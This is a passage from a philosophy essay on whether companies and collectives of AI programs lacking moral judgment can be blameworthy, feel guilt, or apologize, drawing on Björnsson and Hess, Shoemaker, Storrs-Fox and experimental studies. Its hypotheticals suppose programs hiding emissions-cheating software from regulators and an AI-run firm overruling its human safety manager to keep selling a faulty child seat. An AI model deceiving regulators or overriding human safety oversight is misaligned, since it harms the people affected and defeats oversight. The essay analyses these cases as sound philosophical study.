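They could demand a richer evaluative standpoint. Watson suggests that psychopaths differ from Psychlops because they live among us as colleagues, competitors and relatives. They can also reflect on the pain they cause and endorse it, and oppose other people's aims as such. None of this requires moral understanding, and some of it might be true of the chemical company. The company could negotiate with the fishermen downstream, keep its promises to them only while that was profitable, and reconsider its policy after each complaint and reaffirm it. But the standard can't require the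 company to understand why the fishermen's complaint matters, because the company would then need moral judgment, and ACME would again have an excuse.

A richer standard solves the problem only if the collective meets it and the members don't. This is plausible for hundreds of simple programs that each do one small job, but much less plausible for five advanced AI agents, since any one of them could negotiate with the fishermen and review the policy by itself.

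The other option is to keep a fairly low standard but say that an agent that meets it is responsible in only one way. Altehenger and colleagues take this view of AI systems, claiming only that they can be blameworthy in the attributability sense, one of several kinds of responsibility that Shoemaker and others distinguish. This makes it fitting to think badly of a system and disapprove of what it did, but they don't argue that it makes resentment fitting. Knudsen says something similar about what he calls group psychopaths, groups such as the fictional Soylent Corporation that can deliberate and decide but can't respond to moral reasons. He thinks such groups are not full moral agents but are still answerable, so we can aptly disapprove of their judgments.

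Limited blame of this kind can still be worthwhile. Altehenger and colleagues say it lets people protest, show their values, and start a conversation about what happened. One might object that people could do all this by blaming a system that didn't deserve it. Altehenger and colleagues agree that such blame might be justified overall, but say it would be unfitting, like being amused by a joke that isn't funny.

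If there are different kinds of responsibility, a member can have one kind and lack another. The chemical company might deserve disapproval but not resentment, while its simple programs deserve neither. It would then be possible for a collective of non-responsible members to be blameworthy in the attributability sense, but it might still be true that no such collective can deserve resentment. In a collective of advanced AI agents, the members might deserve disapproval as well as the group. If so, the group's blameworthiness would not show whether responsibility can come from non-responsible parts.

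Piovarchy would resist this way out, because he presents attributionism as an account of blameworthiness itself, not of one kind among several. Talbert also thinks that an agent who expresses such a judgment is open to resentment. But he suggests that even if resentment is fitting only towards those who could have understood the wrong, there would still be a closely related emotion that responds just to the fact that a rational agent has deliberately and without justification set itself against our interests. If the chemical company is rational enough to count as such an agent, people who fall ill could aptly feel this emotion towards it, and they might not notice that it wasn't resentment.

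## Resentment, remorse and apology when no member is responsible

The difference between resentment and the related emotion that Talbert describes matters because when we resent someone, we seem to ask for a response that the chemical company may be unable to give. P. F. Strawson thought that we resent people for how little they care about us, not just for the harm they do. If a stranger slips on ice and knocks you over, you have nothing to resent, even if you break your wrist. But you would resent being pushed over by a stranger who wanted to get to a taxi first, even if the injury were no worse, because he treated you as an obstacle.

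A passer-by may feel indignant on your behalf, and the stranger may feel guilty. Strawson thought that resentment, indignation and guilt are connected because all three rest on a demand that people show each other reasonable regard. Many philosophers infer that we can fully blame only a being that is capable of guilt. When you angrily tell the stranger what he did, you want him to accept that he wronged you, and people normally accept this by feeling guilty. If he could never feel guilty, he could still pay your medical bills, but perhaps only to end your complaints.

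Paul Russell compares someone who can't feel guilt with someone who can't feel fear. A man without fear can learn that a road is dangerous, but the danger won't draw his attention when he is thinking about something else or make him step back. Similarly, an agent that can't feel guilt might know that it did wrong without being moved by it.

### A company that responds to its own fault

Björnsson and Hess (2017), in *Corporate Crocodile Tears*, argue that companies can meet this requirement. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

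1. A company can have states that do the work of beliefs, desires and intentions, and it can act freely on them.
2. What guilt contributes to moral agency is what it leads an agent to notice and do, not how it feels.
3. A company can have a state that leads it to notice and do the same things.
4. Therefore, if a company can be an agent at all, it can also meet the requirement that moral agents be capable of guilt.

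They call such a state a moral equivalent of guilt, and leave open whether it is strictly guilt. On their account, people who feel guilty believe they are to blame for something bad because they lacked proper regard. They keep thinking about it, feel sad or angry with themselves, and become submissive. They tend to apologize, put up with harsh treatment, compensate the victim and change their ways, and they do at least some of this directly because they were at fault. This last feature is the hardest to find in a company, since a calculating company could do the same things to protect its share price.

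The example for the third step is Acme, a small chemical manufacturer that shares its name with Piovarchy's company but is committed to being environmentally responsible as well as profitable. A competitor, B-Corp, publicly accuses Acme's new production line of polluting a river. Acme quickly investigates and finds that the line lacks certain safety measures and has apparently been using too much solvent. The board votes unanimously that Acme is responsible. Acme reprimands the managers who designed the line and hires a consultant to find out what went wrong. It becomes almost obsequious about other environmental issues, gives money to causes connected with the river, and begins preparing for an expensive clean-up.

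Suppose the investigators then discover that B-Corp polluted the river and accused Acme to escape blame. Acme withdraws its apologies, publishes the findings and considers how to retaliate, and its plans get harsher as B-Corp denies everything. Björnsson and Hess regard this response as the equivalent of indignation.

They say all of this could happen even if no member believed that Acme had done anything wrong. The directors vote on what Acme should think, given its evidence and commitments, and employees carry out the resulting policies as they would any others. Acme apologizes because its position is that one apologizes after causing harm. It may have adopted that position partly to protect its image, but human guilt may also have evolved because it was useful.

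The directors' reasons are a bigger problem than Björnsson and Hess allow when they say that these reasons are irrelevant to what Acme's position is. If every director voted to accept responsibility because a publicity firm predicted that this would cost least, it would be doubtful that Acme was responding to its fault. Björnsson and Hess can answer that Acme's response should be judged by how its position works once adopted. If Acme kept paying for the clean-up after newspapers stopped covering it, its payments would no longer depend on publicity. This seems a reasonable test, and we apply it to people too, but a company can't pass it until some time after it apologizes.

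Acme feels no pain, though, and Baddorf thinks that angry people want the wrongdoer to feel some. Björnsson and Hess deny that pain is strictly necessary for moral agency. They add that a guilty company undergoes something comparable, because its new values clash with habits and commitments formed under the old ones, and it wants to avoid this conflict. This is less convincing for a group of programs. Acme's staff may need months to unlearn their habits, but a group of programs might rewrite all its members' instructions in a minute and change its values with hardly any conflict. Indignant people who want disruption would therefore get less of it from groups that are easier to reform.

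### Whether members must be able to feel guilt

Björnsson and Hess say only that members need not feel guilty, not that they could be incapable of guilt. The members of Acme, the company in their example, presumably are capable of it. Acme learns from them how someone responsible for harm ought to react. Some employees become more careful because the public outcry has sensitized them. Acme can also hire people with an especially good practical understanding of responsibility and guilt, who will spot likely violations of its standards. Russell suggested to Björnsson and Hess that a company's guilt will normally go deeper if its members are also disposed to feel guilty. They agree but think it can go deep enough without this.

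Most of these jobs don't obviously require a member who can feel guilt. A program could compare solvent records with the design of the production line, and a handbook could require those who cause harm to apologize and pay. The hardest job to reassign is noticing moral problems that no handbook lists. Björnsson and Hess say Acme could instead write its commitments into policies or rely on its culture. But a written policy has the same weakness as the clinic's rule, which blocked chest compressions because the doctor hadn't foreseen the need for them, and Acme's culture consists largely of the habits of people who can tell right from wrong.

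Still, Björnsson and Hess can't require a group to have members who feel guilt. They hold that something other than feeling could serve the function of guilt in a company. They also compare the members' influence on a company to the influence of events inside a person's head on that person, and those events aren't moral agents. So if a group of programs could together notice its wrongs, respond to them directly and reform, Björnsson and Hess would have to accept that the group met the requirement as well as Acme does. They needn't accept that any programs could do this. They mention learning machines near the end of their article, but only to ask when such machines would become moral agents.

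Björnsson and Hess admit that some readers will take their conclusion as a *reductio* of functionalism about moral agency, rejecting functionalism because they can't believe what it implies. Other readers may decide that companies aren't agents. Replacing Acme's staff with programs makes both reactions more tempting. When the staff are human, we can easily picture an ashamed manager behind the reprimands and the donations. If the story no longer convinces us once she is gone, then picturing her may have done more to make Acme's guilt believable than its policies did. But a functionalist could reply that we just doubt that programs could do her job, and that we might stop doubting it if we saw them do it.

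### Anger at BP

Amy Sepinwall rejects the claim that guilt matters only for what it leads an agent to notice and do. According to Shoemaker's *Blameworthy but Unblamable* (2019), she argues that genuine moral responsibility requires the experience of guilt, which companies lack. Collins would answer that companies can get this experience from their members. If they can't, Sepinwall's argument exempts both Acme and an automated copy of Acme from moral responsibility because neither can experience guilt, whatever their members are like.

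Shoemaker sympathizes with Sepinwall but bases his own argument on remorse, because he is willing to grant that a company could have an equivalent of guilt. He was living in New Orleans in 2010 when the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded. Eleven workers died, and nearly five million barrels of oil leaked into the Gulf of Mexico. People were furious with BP but had trouble finding a target for their fury. Many boycotted BP-branded petrol stations, but BP had sold them years before, so the boycott hurt the small businesses that owned them.

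Shoemaker sees a paradox in blaming a company such as BP. The company seems blameworthy because it can weigh reasons, decide and act, even when no member endorses its decision. But angry blame doesn't seem apt when its target is a company, and if we can't aptly blame a company, it is hard to see how it could be blameworthy. Michael McKenna explains why such blame seems inapt by comparing blame to a conversation. On his view, resentment makes sense as a message only if its target can understand it as a demand for good will, and a being that can't feel resentment can't understand it that way.

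To find out what angry people want, Shoemaker considers what makes them forgive. Suppose a friend promises to help you move house and doesn't turn up. You may forgive him if he admits his fault, apologizes and offers to pay for a van, but you will probably take back your forgiveness if you discover that he feels no remorse. Psychologists have found that sincere remorse predicts forgiveness far better than anything else. To feel remorse, in Shoemaker's sense, is to see what you did from your victim's perspective and be pained by it. He thinks that angry blame is a demand for this kind of remorse, and that it makes no sense to direct it at BP because BP can't feel remorse. One weakness is that the studies appear to be about people who forgive other people, so they don't show that we want the same thing from a company.

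Björnsson describes a case to Shoemaker in which BP writes to the people it harmed, investigates the spill with independent experts, does all it reasonably can to repair the damage, and holds regular meetings to consider what it might have done differently. Björnsson asks why anyone who got all this would also need BP to feel something. Shoemaker replies that these are decisions and actions, which between people are only signs of the emotional acknowledgment we really want. He adds that BP's apology could be neither sincere nor insincere, because BP has no feelings that could make it either.

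This last claim is too strong. We might find minutes showing that BP had decided to drop its safety programme as soon as press coverage ended. We would then know that its apology was insincere, whatever the directors felt. Shoemaker could reply that the minutes are evidence only of what BP intended, not of whether it ever saw the spill as its victims did. But then his argument depends on empathy, and the point about sincerity adds nothing to it.

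Shoemaker comes close to accepting this. He suggests that remorse may matter only because it is how people show each other that they are sincere. A company might instead show sincerity by setting up a costly response that starts automatically whenever it does wrong. It could then have at least some of the accountability that people have, though he thinks no company does nearly enough now. Such a response might be easier to set up for a group of programs than for BP. But an automatic penalty doesn't by itself make a group sincere. A ticket machine that refunds double the fare whenever it breaks down isn't sorry, because somebody else set it up to do that. The response would have to express the group's own commitment, which it could hardly do if the group had no say in adopting or keeping it.

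Shoemaker's main solution distinguishes kinds of blame. Of the three kinds of responsibility that Baddorf borrows from him, Shoemaker thinks companies have answerability but not accountability. We can therefore blame BP for its bad judgment by aptly disapproving of it and protesting. Protesters ask only for changes in what BP does, so BP can satisfy them whatever its motives. But BP isn't a fit target of anger. It is both blameworthy and blamable as an answerable agent, and neither as an accountable one, so Shoemaker doesn't conclude, despite his title, that an agent can be blameworthy and unblamable in the same sense.

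On this solution, the feelings of a company's members don't seem to affect the company's status. Shoemaker accepts that people can aptly be angry with BP's executives, but he does not accept that this makes BP a target of anger. If a company run by programs could weigh reasons and act on its judgments, it would be just as answerable as BP and no less accountable.

### Demands and the authority to make them

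Stephen Darwall's work suggests a standard somewhere between these. He thinks that to resent someone is to address a demand to them, and that a demand presupposes the authority to make it. Suppose a factory's neighbors demand that the manager stop running a noisy machine at night. She might stop because lack of sleep is bad for people, or because she fears they will sue. But she accepts their demand as a demand only if she stops because they are entitled to insist on it.

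Second-personal competence is Darwall's term for the ability to address demands to others, to recognize the authority of their demands, and to make the same demands of oneself. In a passage that Björnsson and Hess quote, he says that when we hold people responsible, we assume that they can hold themselves responsible from a perspective we share with them. In people, holding oneself responsible usually involves guilt, but one could define the ability without mentioning any feeling.

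Darwall wrote about persons, but we can ask whether a group has this competence. His remarks on indignation suggest a way to tell. Our indignation fades if we learn that someone could not have known what he was doing, but if we learn that confronting him would only provoke him, we may keep quiet and still be just as indignant. A group that understood demands would make the same distinction. For example, it would take a sound complaint from one poor villager more seriously than a baseless one from its largest customer. It would also sometimes conclude that it had wronged people who had never complained.

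This standard is more demanding than Shoemaker's answerability. Piovarchy's ACME can explain why it cut down the forest and can judge one plan more profitable than another, but it can't recognize that the villagers have any authority to object. It would be answerable but not second-personally competent, at least about the forest. A group of programs would need to represent people as entitled to make claims on it, not just as sources of cost. If no member could do this, the group would have to build the ability from simpler ones, and would face the same difficulty as the clinic. Lacking feelings wouldn't exclude the group unless Véliz is right that understanding why such claims matter requires having felt something.

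### What Volkswagen's apology could mean

An apology is the usual way to accept a demand of this kind after failing to meet it. To apologize for a delay, an airline has to tell its passengers that it caused the delay, wronged them by doing so, and has no adequate excuse. It also normally commits itself to behaving better, so passengers would have a further complaint if it did the same thing a month later. An airline that says it regrets a delay caused by fog hasn't apologized in this sense, because it admits no fault.

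A group needs someone to apologize on its behalf, and not every member can. If a junior mechanic at an airline writes to a passenger that the company behaved disgracefully, he may be right, but the company hasn't apologized. The speaker needs authority to commit the group to what the apology involves, including the admission of fault and any promise of compensation. She needn't have done anything wrong herself; prime ministers have apologized for things their countries did before they were born.

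In September 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that cheated emissions tests. Its chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, apologized for breaking the trust of customers and the public. A few days later he resigned, saying he wasn't aware of any wrongdoing on his own part. These statements are consistent, because he could apologize for what Volkswagen did, as the person with authority to speak for it, while denying that he was personally at fault.

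Now suppose that Volkswagen had no human members. A group of programs designed the software and hid it from regulators, and one of them, with full authority to speak for the group, issued the same apology. Even if no member could mean it, the apology might still commit Volkswagen to something. The company could admit what it had done, buy back the cars and let others inspect its test results, and customers could hold it to its word. A collective of simple programs could do this much if it could make and keep plans.

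A customer might also want Volkswagen to believe that deceiving her was wrong. Whether it could believe this depends on whether the programs could together make moral judgments. If they couldn't, "wrong" in the apology would mean no more than "impermissible" in the clinic's output. She could test this by raising something the apology didn't mention, such as that she bought the car because her son has asthma and the advertisements promised clean air. A group that understood what it had done wrong would see that it had done more to her than overcharge her for a car, while one that had only learned to apologize for illegal software might send her the standard refund.

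The customer might also want somebody to feel sorry. If so, an apology from unfeeling programs would disappoint her, unless the group as a whole could feel something. An apology from the real Volkswagen might disappoint her too, because its board could have approved the text without any member feeling remorse. Bill Wringe proposes that a group's expression of remorse is insincere when its actions don't match its words. Björnsson and Hess object that a group could act as it said it would and still do so for the wrong reasons. By their standard, an apology from a human board that felt nothing could be sincere if the company responded directly to its fault, and so could an apology from the programs.

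The remaining difference is that the human board's indifference can change. A director might meet the customer's son and realize what the company had done, and then someone behind the apology would fully mean it. This is a reason to prefer dealing with the human company, but it isn't clear that it makes the original apology any better. How much it matters also depends on the wrong. People who were cheated over a car may mostly want the truth and their money back, while parents whose child died may not accept anything from a company that has no one in it who can grieve with them.

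### Whom people blame

Experiments suggest that many people hold robots blameworthy. Collins's argument from robots uses the premise that we don't, and Robert Sparrow wrote that we typically balk at the idea that machines could be morally responsible. Stuart and Kneer ran an early experiment, reported in *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), before chatbots came into wide use. They analysed answers from 513 people recruited online in the United States.

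Each participant read one of twelve versions of a story about a farming company called Shill & Co. In the story, Jarvis manages the company's potato fields and uses a new fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting company, or a robot with artificial intelligence that can make its own decisions, and either knows about the pollution or doesn't. Either a dry season concentrates the pollution and many people fall seriously ill, or heavy rain dilutes it and nobody does. Participants rated how wrong the action was and how much blame Jarvis deserved, each on a scale from 1 to 7.

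The table gives each factor's effect size as partial eta squared, where 0 means the factor made no difference.

| Factor | Effect on wrongness | Effect on blame |
|---|---|---|
| Employee, company or robot | .001 (not significant) | .038 |
| Whether Jarvis knew | .189 | .219 |
| Whether people fell ill | .018 | .002 (not significant) |

Participants blamed the company almost exactly as much as the employee. They blamed the robot somewhat less, mainly in the versions where people fell ill. When the robot knew about the pollution, they also blamed it less if people fell ill than if nobody did. Stuart and Kneer hypothesize that when there are victims, people look for a human who can answer for the harm, and so become less willing to blame a robot.

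The experiment also tested whether people were speaking figuratively when they said that the robot knew about the pollution. Participants could agree or disagree that Jarvis knew, that Jarvis "knew" in quotation marks, that Jarvis had information, and that Jarvis was aware. If they had been speaking figuratively, they should have preferred the cautious wordings for the robot, but they did not. However, the story included the statement that the robot knew, so participants may partly have been accepting what they had read.

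*Who's to Blame* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies with 628 participants in total. The scenarios described accidents and decisions in driving, medicine and war in which a human and a machine each acted independently. In the first two studies, participants blamed an agent more if it broke a norm than if it followed one, and the difference was about the same for humans and machines. In the third, the more blame one agent received, the less the other received, regardless of which was the machine.

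This third result is relevant to Véliz's fear that people will use machines to escape blame. Participants tended to divide blame between agents, though Erskine may be right that one agent's responsibility need not shrink because another is responsible too. But the studies concerned a human and a machine acting side by side, so they don't show that people would excuse a machine's designers. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) addresses a related question by comparing how mock jurors divide fault when they can and can't assign some to an AI system.

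The evidence is mixed. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) describes one experiment in which people blamed an automated driver less than a human one when both made mistakes, and another in which people blamed automated drivers more in every situation tested. *A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents* (Tok, Powell and Guellaï, 2026) covers 36 studies and concludes that people credit machines with "incomplete" or "partial" moral agency. Many of those studies measured moral agency only indirectly, for example by asking about blame, because researchers have only recently developed a direct measure.

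None of this shows that machines are fit to be blamed. The review found that people's views of a machine's moral agency may depend on how it looks, on their own age and on their culture, but giving a robot a face doesn't make it responsible. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* reports experiments in which leading people to see more of a mind in an AI system made them blame it more. This suggests that people blame machines because they think machines have minds, and they could be mistaken about that. Similarly, people who thought a sailor's ghost had caused a storm might blame the ghost, but their blame wouldn't be evidence that it had caused the storm.

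Some followers of Strawson would give the experiments more weight. They think there is no standard of responsibility outside our practice of holding each other responsible, so if the practice came to include machines, machines would be responsible. But the practice includes withdrawing blame when we learn that someone lacks the relevant capacities. Someone who rates a robot after reading a few sentences about it is reacting before she has learned anything about its capacities. It would be more informative to see whether she still blamed the robot after hearing that it couldn't understand why illness is bad.

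The experiments count against the claim that people find it absurd to blame a machine. Collins's premise is therefore safer as the claim that we shouldn't hold robots blameworthy, but then it needs a defence that doesn't appeal to what people ordinarily do. People's equal treatment of the employee and the company also suggests that blaming a group comes naturally, but it doesn't show whether they would blame a group of non-responsible members, because participants who read about a subcontractor presumably imagined people working there.

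Researchers could investigate this by giving participants stories about a company that differ only in whether its staff are people or programs. They could ask separately about anger, disapproval and the wish for an apology, since a single rating of blame can't distinguish Shoemaker's view from that of Björnsson and Hess. If participants disapproved equally of both companies but were angry only with the one staffed by people, defenders of Björnsson and Hess would have to explain why, perhaps by arguing that the anger was directed at the staff.

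## Organizations with only a few human members

Comparing all-human companies with all-AI companies leaves out those that have both kinds of member. On his homepage, Storrs-Fox predicts that many of the most consequential group agents will soon become mixed groups, with human and AI members, or be replaced by them. The people in a mixed group can deserve blame, so it isn't a collective of non-responsible members. But it raises much the same problem if those people have nothing to do with the harm the group causes.

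### Moral grasp in the right place

Storrs-Fox begins with Britain's infected blood scandal. The National Health Service gave contaminated blood products to thousands of patients although it knew the risk, and an official report found that the state covered this up. Many doctors, managers and politicians deserve blame for their part, but each may deserve fairly little because they contributed little, worked under pressure, or didn't fully understand the situation. Storrs-Fox thinks the only agent fully culpable for a catastrophe on this scale may be the British state.

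He then asks what would happen if AI agents took over many of the jobs in such a group. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. An agent is culpable for an act only if it could bring a grasp of moral matters to bear on that act.
2. AI agents, at least for now, have no such grasp, so a mixed group has to get it from its human members.
3. The group can bring their grasp to bear on an act only if humans play an appropriate role in bringing the act about.
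4. Therefore, a mixed group is culpable for an act only if humans play an appropriate role in bringing it about.

The first step requires an organization to be able to apply its moral grasp to what it does, as well as to have one. A sleepwalker who breaks a neighbour's window can tell right from wrong, but she can't use this ability while she is asleep. Similarly, a hospital might employ people who carefully review the ethics of its research while software buys its blood products without input from anyone. The hospital would have a moral grasp but couldn't apply it to the purchases.

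The second step is the most doubtful, because members who each lack moral judgment might be able to produce it together. If programs could do this, a mixed group wouldn't need a human in any particular role.

The conclusion also leaves open which roles are appropriate. A human might order an act, approve it, monitor it with the power to stop it, or write the procedure that leads to it. In 2024 Storrs-Fox promised to specify the roles in a later post, but he doesn't appear to have published an answer yet. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025), the agenda of an Oxford workshop, lists a talk by him on whether a mixed group can be blameworthy, and his homepage lists a paper on group agency and AI as under review.

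### Blaming only the humans

A mixed group may be the only group agent there is to blame, because its human members may not form a group agent of their own that could be blamed instead. Storrs-Fox compares them to the left-handed employees of a company, who probably don't form a group agent that leaves out the right-handed ones. The left-handers coordinate only as part of the whole company, and they have no goals or actions as left-handers. If AI agents took over all the right-handed employees' jobs, the left-handers still wouldn't become a group agent.

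This is convincing when the humans are scattered through the organization, but less so when they work together at the top. Five human directors who meet every month, vote and keep minutes might be a group agent even if programs do everything else. Storrs-Fox can accept this, since he claims only that many possible mixed groups contain no human group agent.

An individualist will answer that the scattered humans needn't form an agent, because we can blame each of them for what they did. Storrs-Fox points out that each may deserve very little blame. But some harms may exceed the blame that anyone deserves for them, as List says about the *Herald of Free Enterprise*. So the left-handed example shows that the human members often can't bear the blame in the group's place, but it doesn't show that the mixed group is blameworthy.

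### Hybrid agents and human-machine collectives

Storrs-Fox doesn't want to blame the AI members for anything, but some philosophers do. According to *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, Neuhäuser thinks that people and machines can form collectives called hybrid agents, which may meet the conditions of moral agency, and that the machines in them carry some responsibility for their part. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that if a robot can't be a moral agent, it can't be partly responsible either.

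This seems right, because something that can't deserve blame doesn't take a share of it, however much it contributes to a harm. Suppose a burglar trains a dog to pull keys through a letterbox. He can't pass any of the blame to the dog, even though he couldn't have got into the house without it.

Hakli and Mäkelä also deny that a hybrid group can be responsible if its machines aren't. They hold the members of ordinary groups ultimately responsible because those members have control. It is natural to extend this to the people in a hybrid group, but they may not control what the machines do. Hakli and Mäkelä recognize that adding more people doesn't solve this problem, because there may be no collection of human beings with enough knowledge and control. If they are also right about hybrid groups, some harms will have no agent responsible for them.

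Conradie, Kempt and colleagues (2025), in *Collectives in cases of human-machine interaction*, propose avoiding this result by treating a person and a machine as a morally relevant collective if they interact closely enough, even if the machine isn't an agent. For example, a radiologist might study a scan with a program that marks a suspicious shadow. She asks the program to compare the scan with an earlier one, it lowers its estimate of the risk, and she decides that the shadow is harmless. If the patient turns out to have cancer, we could hold the pair responsible without singling out the radiologist or treating the program as responsible for anything.

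Conradie and colleagues argue for this on pragmatic grounds. They say that changing our concept of collective responsibility would help us deal with harms for which no individual seems responsible. But needing someone to blame doesn't make anyone a fit target of blame. They can reply that they are proposing a better practice, not describing responsibility as we now understand it. They would then have to explain what blaming the pair involves. An angry patient can complain only to the radiologist, who may correctly say that the mistake wasn't hers alone. The pair has no funds, policies or spokesman of its own, so it can't apologize or reform unless the hospital does so for it. The hospital therefore looks like a better candidate for blame than the pair.

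Still, the emphasis on interaction is useful. A manager who clicks "approve" on whatever a program produces barely interacts with it, so the two probably wouldn't form a collective of this kind.

### Replacing ten people one at a time

Suppose a company that makes children's car seats has ten employees: a director, a designer, a safety manager, a buyer, a production planner, a complaints handler, a lawyer, an accountant, a marketing manager and a payroll clerk. Over several years, the company replaces them with AI agents, one at a time. Each agent does the routine work as well as the person it replaced, but can't tell right from wrong. At some stage during this process, tests show that a buckle sometimes opens in a crash, and the company keeps selling the seat because a recall would wipe out its profits.

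The company's blameworthiness depends partly on whether its moral judgment comes from members who have such judgment or could be formed by members who lack it.

| Human employees | If moral judgment must be inherited | If moral judgment can be assembled |
|---|---|---|
| Ten | Blameworthy, if their judgment could have affected the sale | Blameworthy, if their judgment or the company's organization could have done this |
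| Three | Depends on whether any of the three could have affected the sale | The same, unless people and programs together can do what the three can't |
| One | Depends on whether this person could have affected the sale | The same, unless the organization can do what this person can't |
| None | Not blameworthy | Blameworthy only if the programs together can make and act on moral judgments |

Someone who thinks moral judgment can be assembled needn't think that this company has assembled any. While it had ten human employees, it may have relied entirely on their sense of right and wrong. If the programs do only routine work, the company loses that judgment when they leave, and both views imply that it isn't blameworthy once nobody is left. The views disagree only if the programs can together do what the people did when the rules gave no guidance, such as noticing a danger that no safety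 standard mentions or changing a policy because a parent's complaint was fair.

These verdicts concern what the company does after each replacement. If it sold the faulty seats while it still had ten people, replacing them later wouldn't clear it of responsibility. What it could understand when it sold them still matters, even if nothing in the company can understand the complaint now.

The stage with one human raises the separate question of whether there is still a group to blame. *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a person whose device does part of her thinking from a collective made up of a person and a machine. In its example, a taxi driver navigates very well with an app and very badly without it. The app isn't autonomous, so the driver and the app aren't two agents working together. If the nine programs act only when the safety manager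 asks them to, the company is similar to the driver with her app, and blaming it comes close to blaming her. If they buy parts, set prices and send out lorries while she is asleep, they are more like her colleagues.

Even if the company is a group agent, blaming it may add little. Suppose the safety manager sees the test results, has the power to stop the sale, and does nothing. She deserves a great deal of blame herself, so we can't defend blaming the company by saying that each individual's share is small.

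But suppose she demands a recall. The company's procedure treats her objection as one consideration among several, and the programs weigh it against the cost and overrule her. She has done what she could, while the company had her moral judgment available and decided against it. This is probably the clearest case in which a company could be blameworthy although its only human member isn't, but only if her objection had a real chance of changing the outcome. If the procedure merely recorded objections, the company would be no better able to use her judgment than ACME was to use its employees' concern for the forest.

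### Where the remaining human works

The one remaining human could have a job other than safety manager. We can compare three versions of the company, each with one human employee and nine programs.

In one version, the safety manager remains. She reads the crash tests and can stop any seat from leaving the factory. If the company sells the faulty seat because she is careless or the programs overrule her, it still had a way to apply moral understanding to the sale.

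In another, only the payroll clerk remains. She understands why it matters that children get hurt, but she never learns about the buckle and couldn't stop the sale if she did. The company might be blameworthy for cheating a supplier's cleaner out of her wages, if the clerk handles that payment, but the clerk's presence can't make it blameworthy for the buckle. Even if she reads about the crashes and feels ashamed, Collins wouldn't count her shame as the company's, because judging its products isn't part of her job.

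In the third case, only the director remains, and the law requires her signature on every batch. She signs 1,200 forms in an eight-hour day, or one every 24 seconds. Each form shows that the tests are complete but not what they found. She can stop a batch from being sold by refusing to sign, but she has no more reason to refuse one form than another.

The director's case shows why control isn't enough. If she could open the test report and had time to read it, the company could have used her judgment, so it would be like a driver who doesn't bother to look in the mirror. If she gets no report and has no time, she signs without applying any moral understanding to the sale. Her signature may even make matters worse, because customers will assume that somebody checked. She may deserve blame for agreeing to sign forms she can't assess, but that is a different fault from knowingly selling a dangerous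 seat.

These cases also raise a problem for Storrs-Fox's condition. The company could have sent the director the test report, and it could have moved the payroll clerk to the safety department. If this means that it could have applied their moral grasp to the sale, then almost any company with a human employee would meet the condition for everything it does. But if the company's capacity depends on how it distributes information, a company could escape blame by keeping its people ignorant.

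A reasonable answer is to distinguish having a capacity from being able to acquire one. Someone who could learn French can't yet answer a letter in French. Similarly, the company has the capacity only if its existing procedures could have brought the buckle to someone who would see what was wrong, without anyone redesigning them first. A "request details" button that the director never presses would count as part of that capacity, but a vacancy in the safety department that the clerk might fill wouldn't. The company that keeps its people ignorant may be blameworthy for deciding to do so if someone with a moral grasp took part in the decision. De Haan would also trace blame for later harms back to that decision, provided that the company regained its capacity for moral judgment.

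A person's position matters more than the number of people. Suppose two companies sell the same faulty seat. One has nine human employees, but a program alone handles safety and decides what to ship. The other's only human employee is its safety manager. On Storrs-Fox's view, the second company could be culpable for the sale while the first isn't. Numbers still make some difference. A single safety manager can fall ill or miss something that a colleague would have noticed, and she has nobody to argue with. In the larger company, an employee who buys parts might hear about the fault from a supplier and raise the alarm, though this matters only if the alarm could change anything.

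### Whether responsibility fades or stops

A company can go from responsible to exempt without any single replacement making the difference. But its responsibility can't fall by a tenth each time a person is replaced if replacing the payroll clerk doesn't affect its responsibility for the buckle and replacing the safety manager removes it.

Telakivi and colleagues offer a better way to think about this, although they discuss individuals. They say the capacities for moral agency come in degrees. A capacity can be more or less reliable, and it can work in a wider or narrower range of situations. But they accept the usual view that an agent becomes responsible only at a certain threshold. They imagine Mari, whose psychiatric condition is so severe that she can't make free choices. A wearable device improves her impulse control enough to take her across the threshold, but only in the part of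 her life that involves regulating her emotions.

Removing people from a company could have the opposite effect. When the safety manager leaves, the company might no longer be responsible for dangerous products, but it could still be responsible for misleading advertisements, because the marketing manager is still there. When the marketing manager leaves, it loses responsibility for those too. The company stops being responsible for each kind of act fairly suddenly, but its overall responsibility would seem to fade one department at a time.

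The company can also become less reliable without losing any members. The safety manager might read every test report, then one in ten, and eventually one in a thousand. It would be arbitrary to say that the company stopped being responsible at exactly one in two hundred, just as there is no precise age at which children become responsible. The manager's workload may only partly excuse a company that is still reliable enough to be responsible, and may not excuse it at all if the company overworked her to save money.

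Courtenage would set a different threshold. He thinks a collective's design doesn't excuse it, because its human members have free will. One person who could change what the company wants might therefore be enough to rule out that excuse, and the company would be excused only when the last such person left.

If moral judgment can be assembled, an organization's responsibility need not decline steadily as it loses human members. The car seat company might lose its responsibility for dangerous products when the safety manager leaves. It might regain that responsibility a year later, despite having fewer human members than before, when somebody reorganizes the programs so that they can understand and act on parents' complaints.

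### Companies without human members in law

The law may already allow an organization to continue after its last human member leaves. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has described how this could happen with an American limited liability company. Someone sets up the company as its only member and signs an operating agreement that commits the company to act on a program's output. She transfers assets to the company and then withdraws. If the company continues to exist without her, the program can in effect own property and make contracts through it. Lawyers disagree about whether this would work, partly because many statutes dissolve a company that goes too long without a member.

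Lynn LoPucki, another legal scholar, is more alarmed by the idea. He calls companies controlled by software "algorithmic entities" and argues that they would be especially useful to criminals and terrorists because there would be no one to imprison. He also thinks they would be hard to ban because governments compete to register companies.

A "member" in Bayern's proposal is an owner, which isn't what philosophers usually mean by a member of a group agent. A company with no owners might employ a hundred people, each able to object to what it does. Another company might have thousands of human shareholders while programs do all its work and make all its decisions. Collins would count those shareholders as members and Hess wouldn't, but either way they may have no more influence over a faulty buckle than the payroll clerk. So we can't tell from the absence of legal members whether a company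 has people in the right positions.

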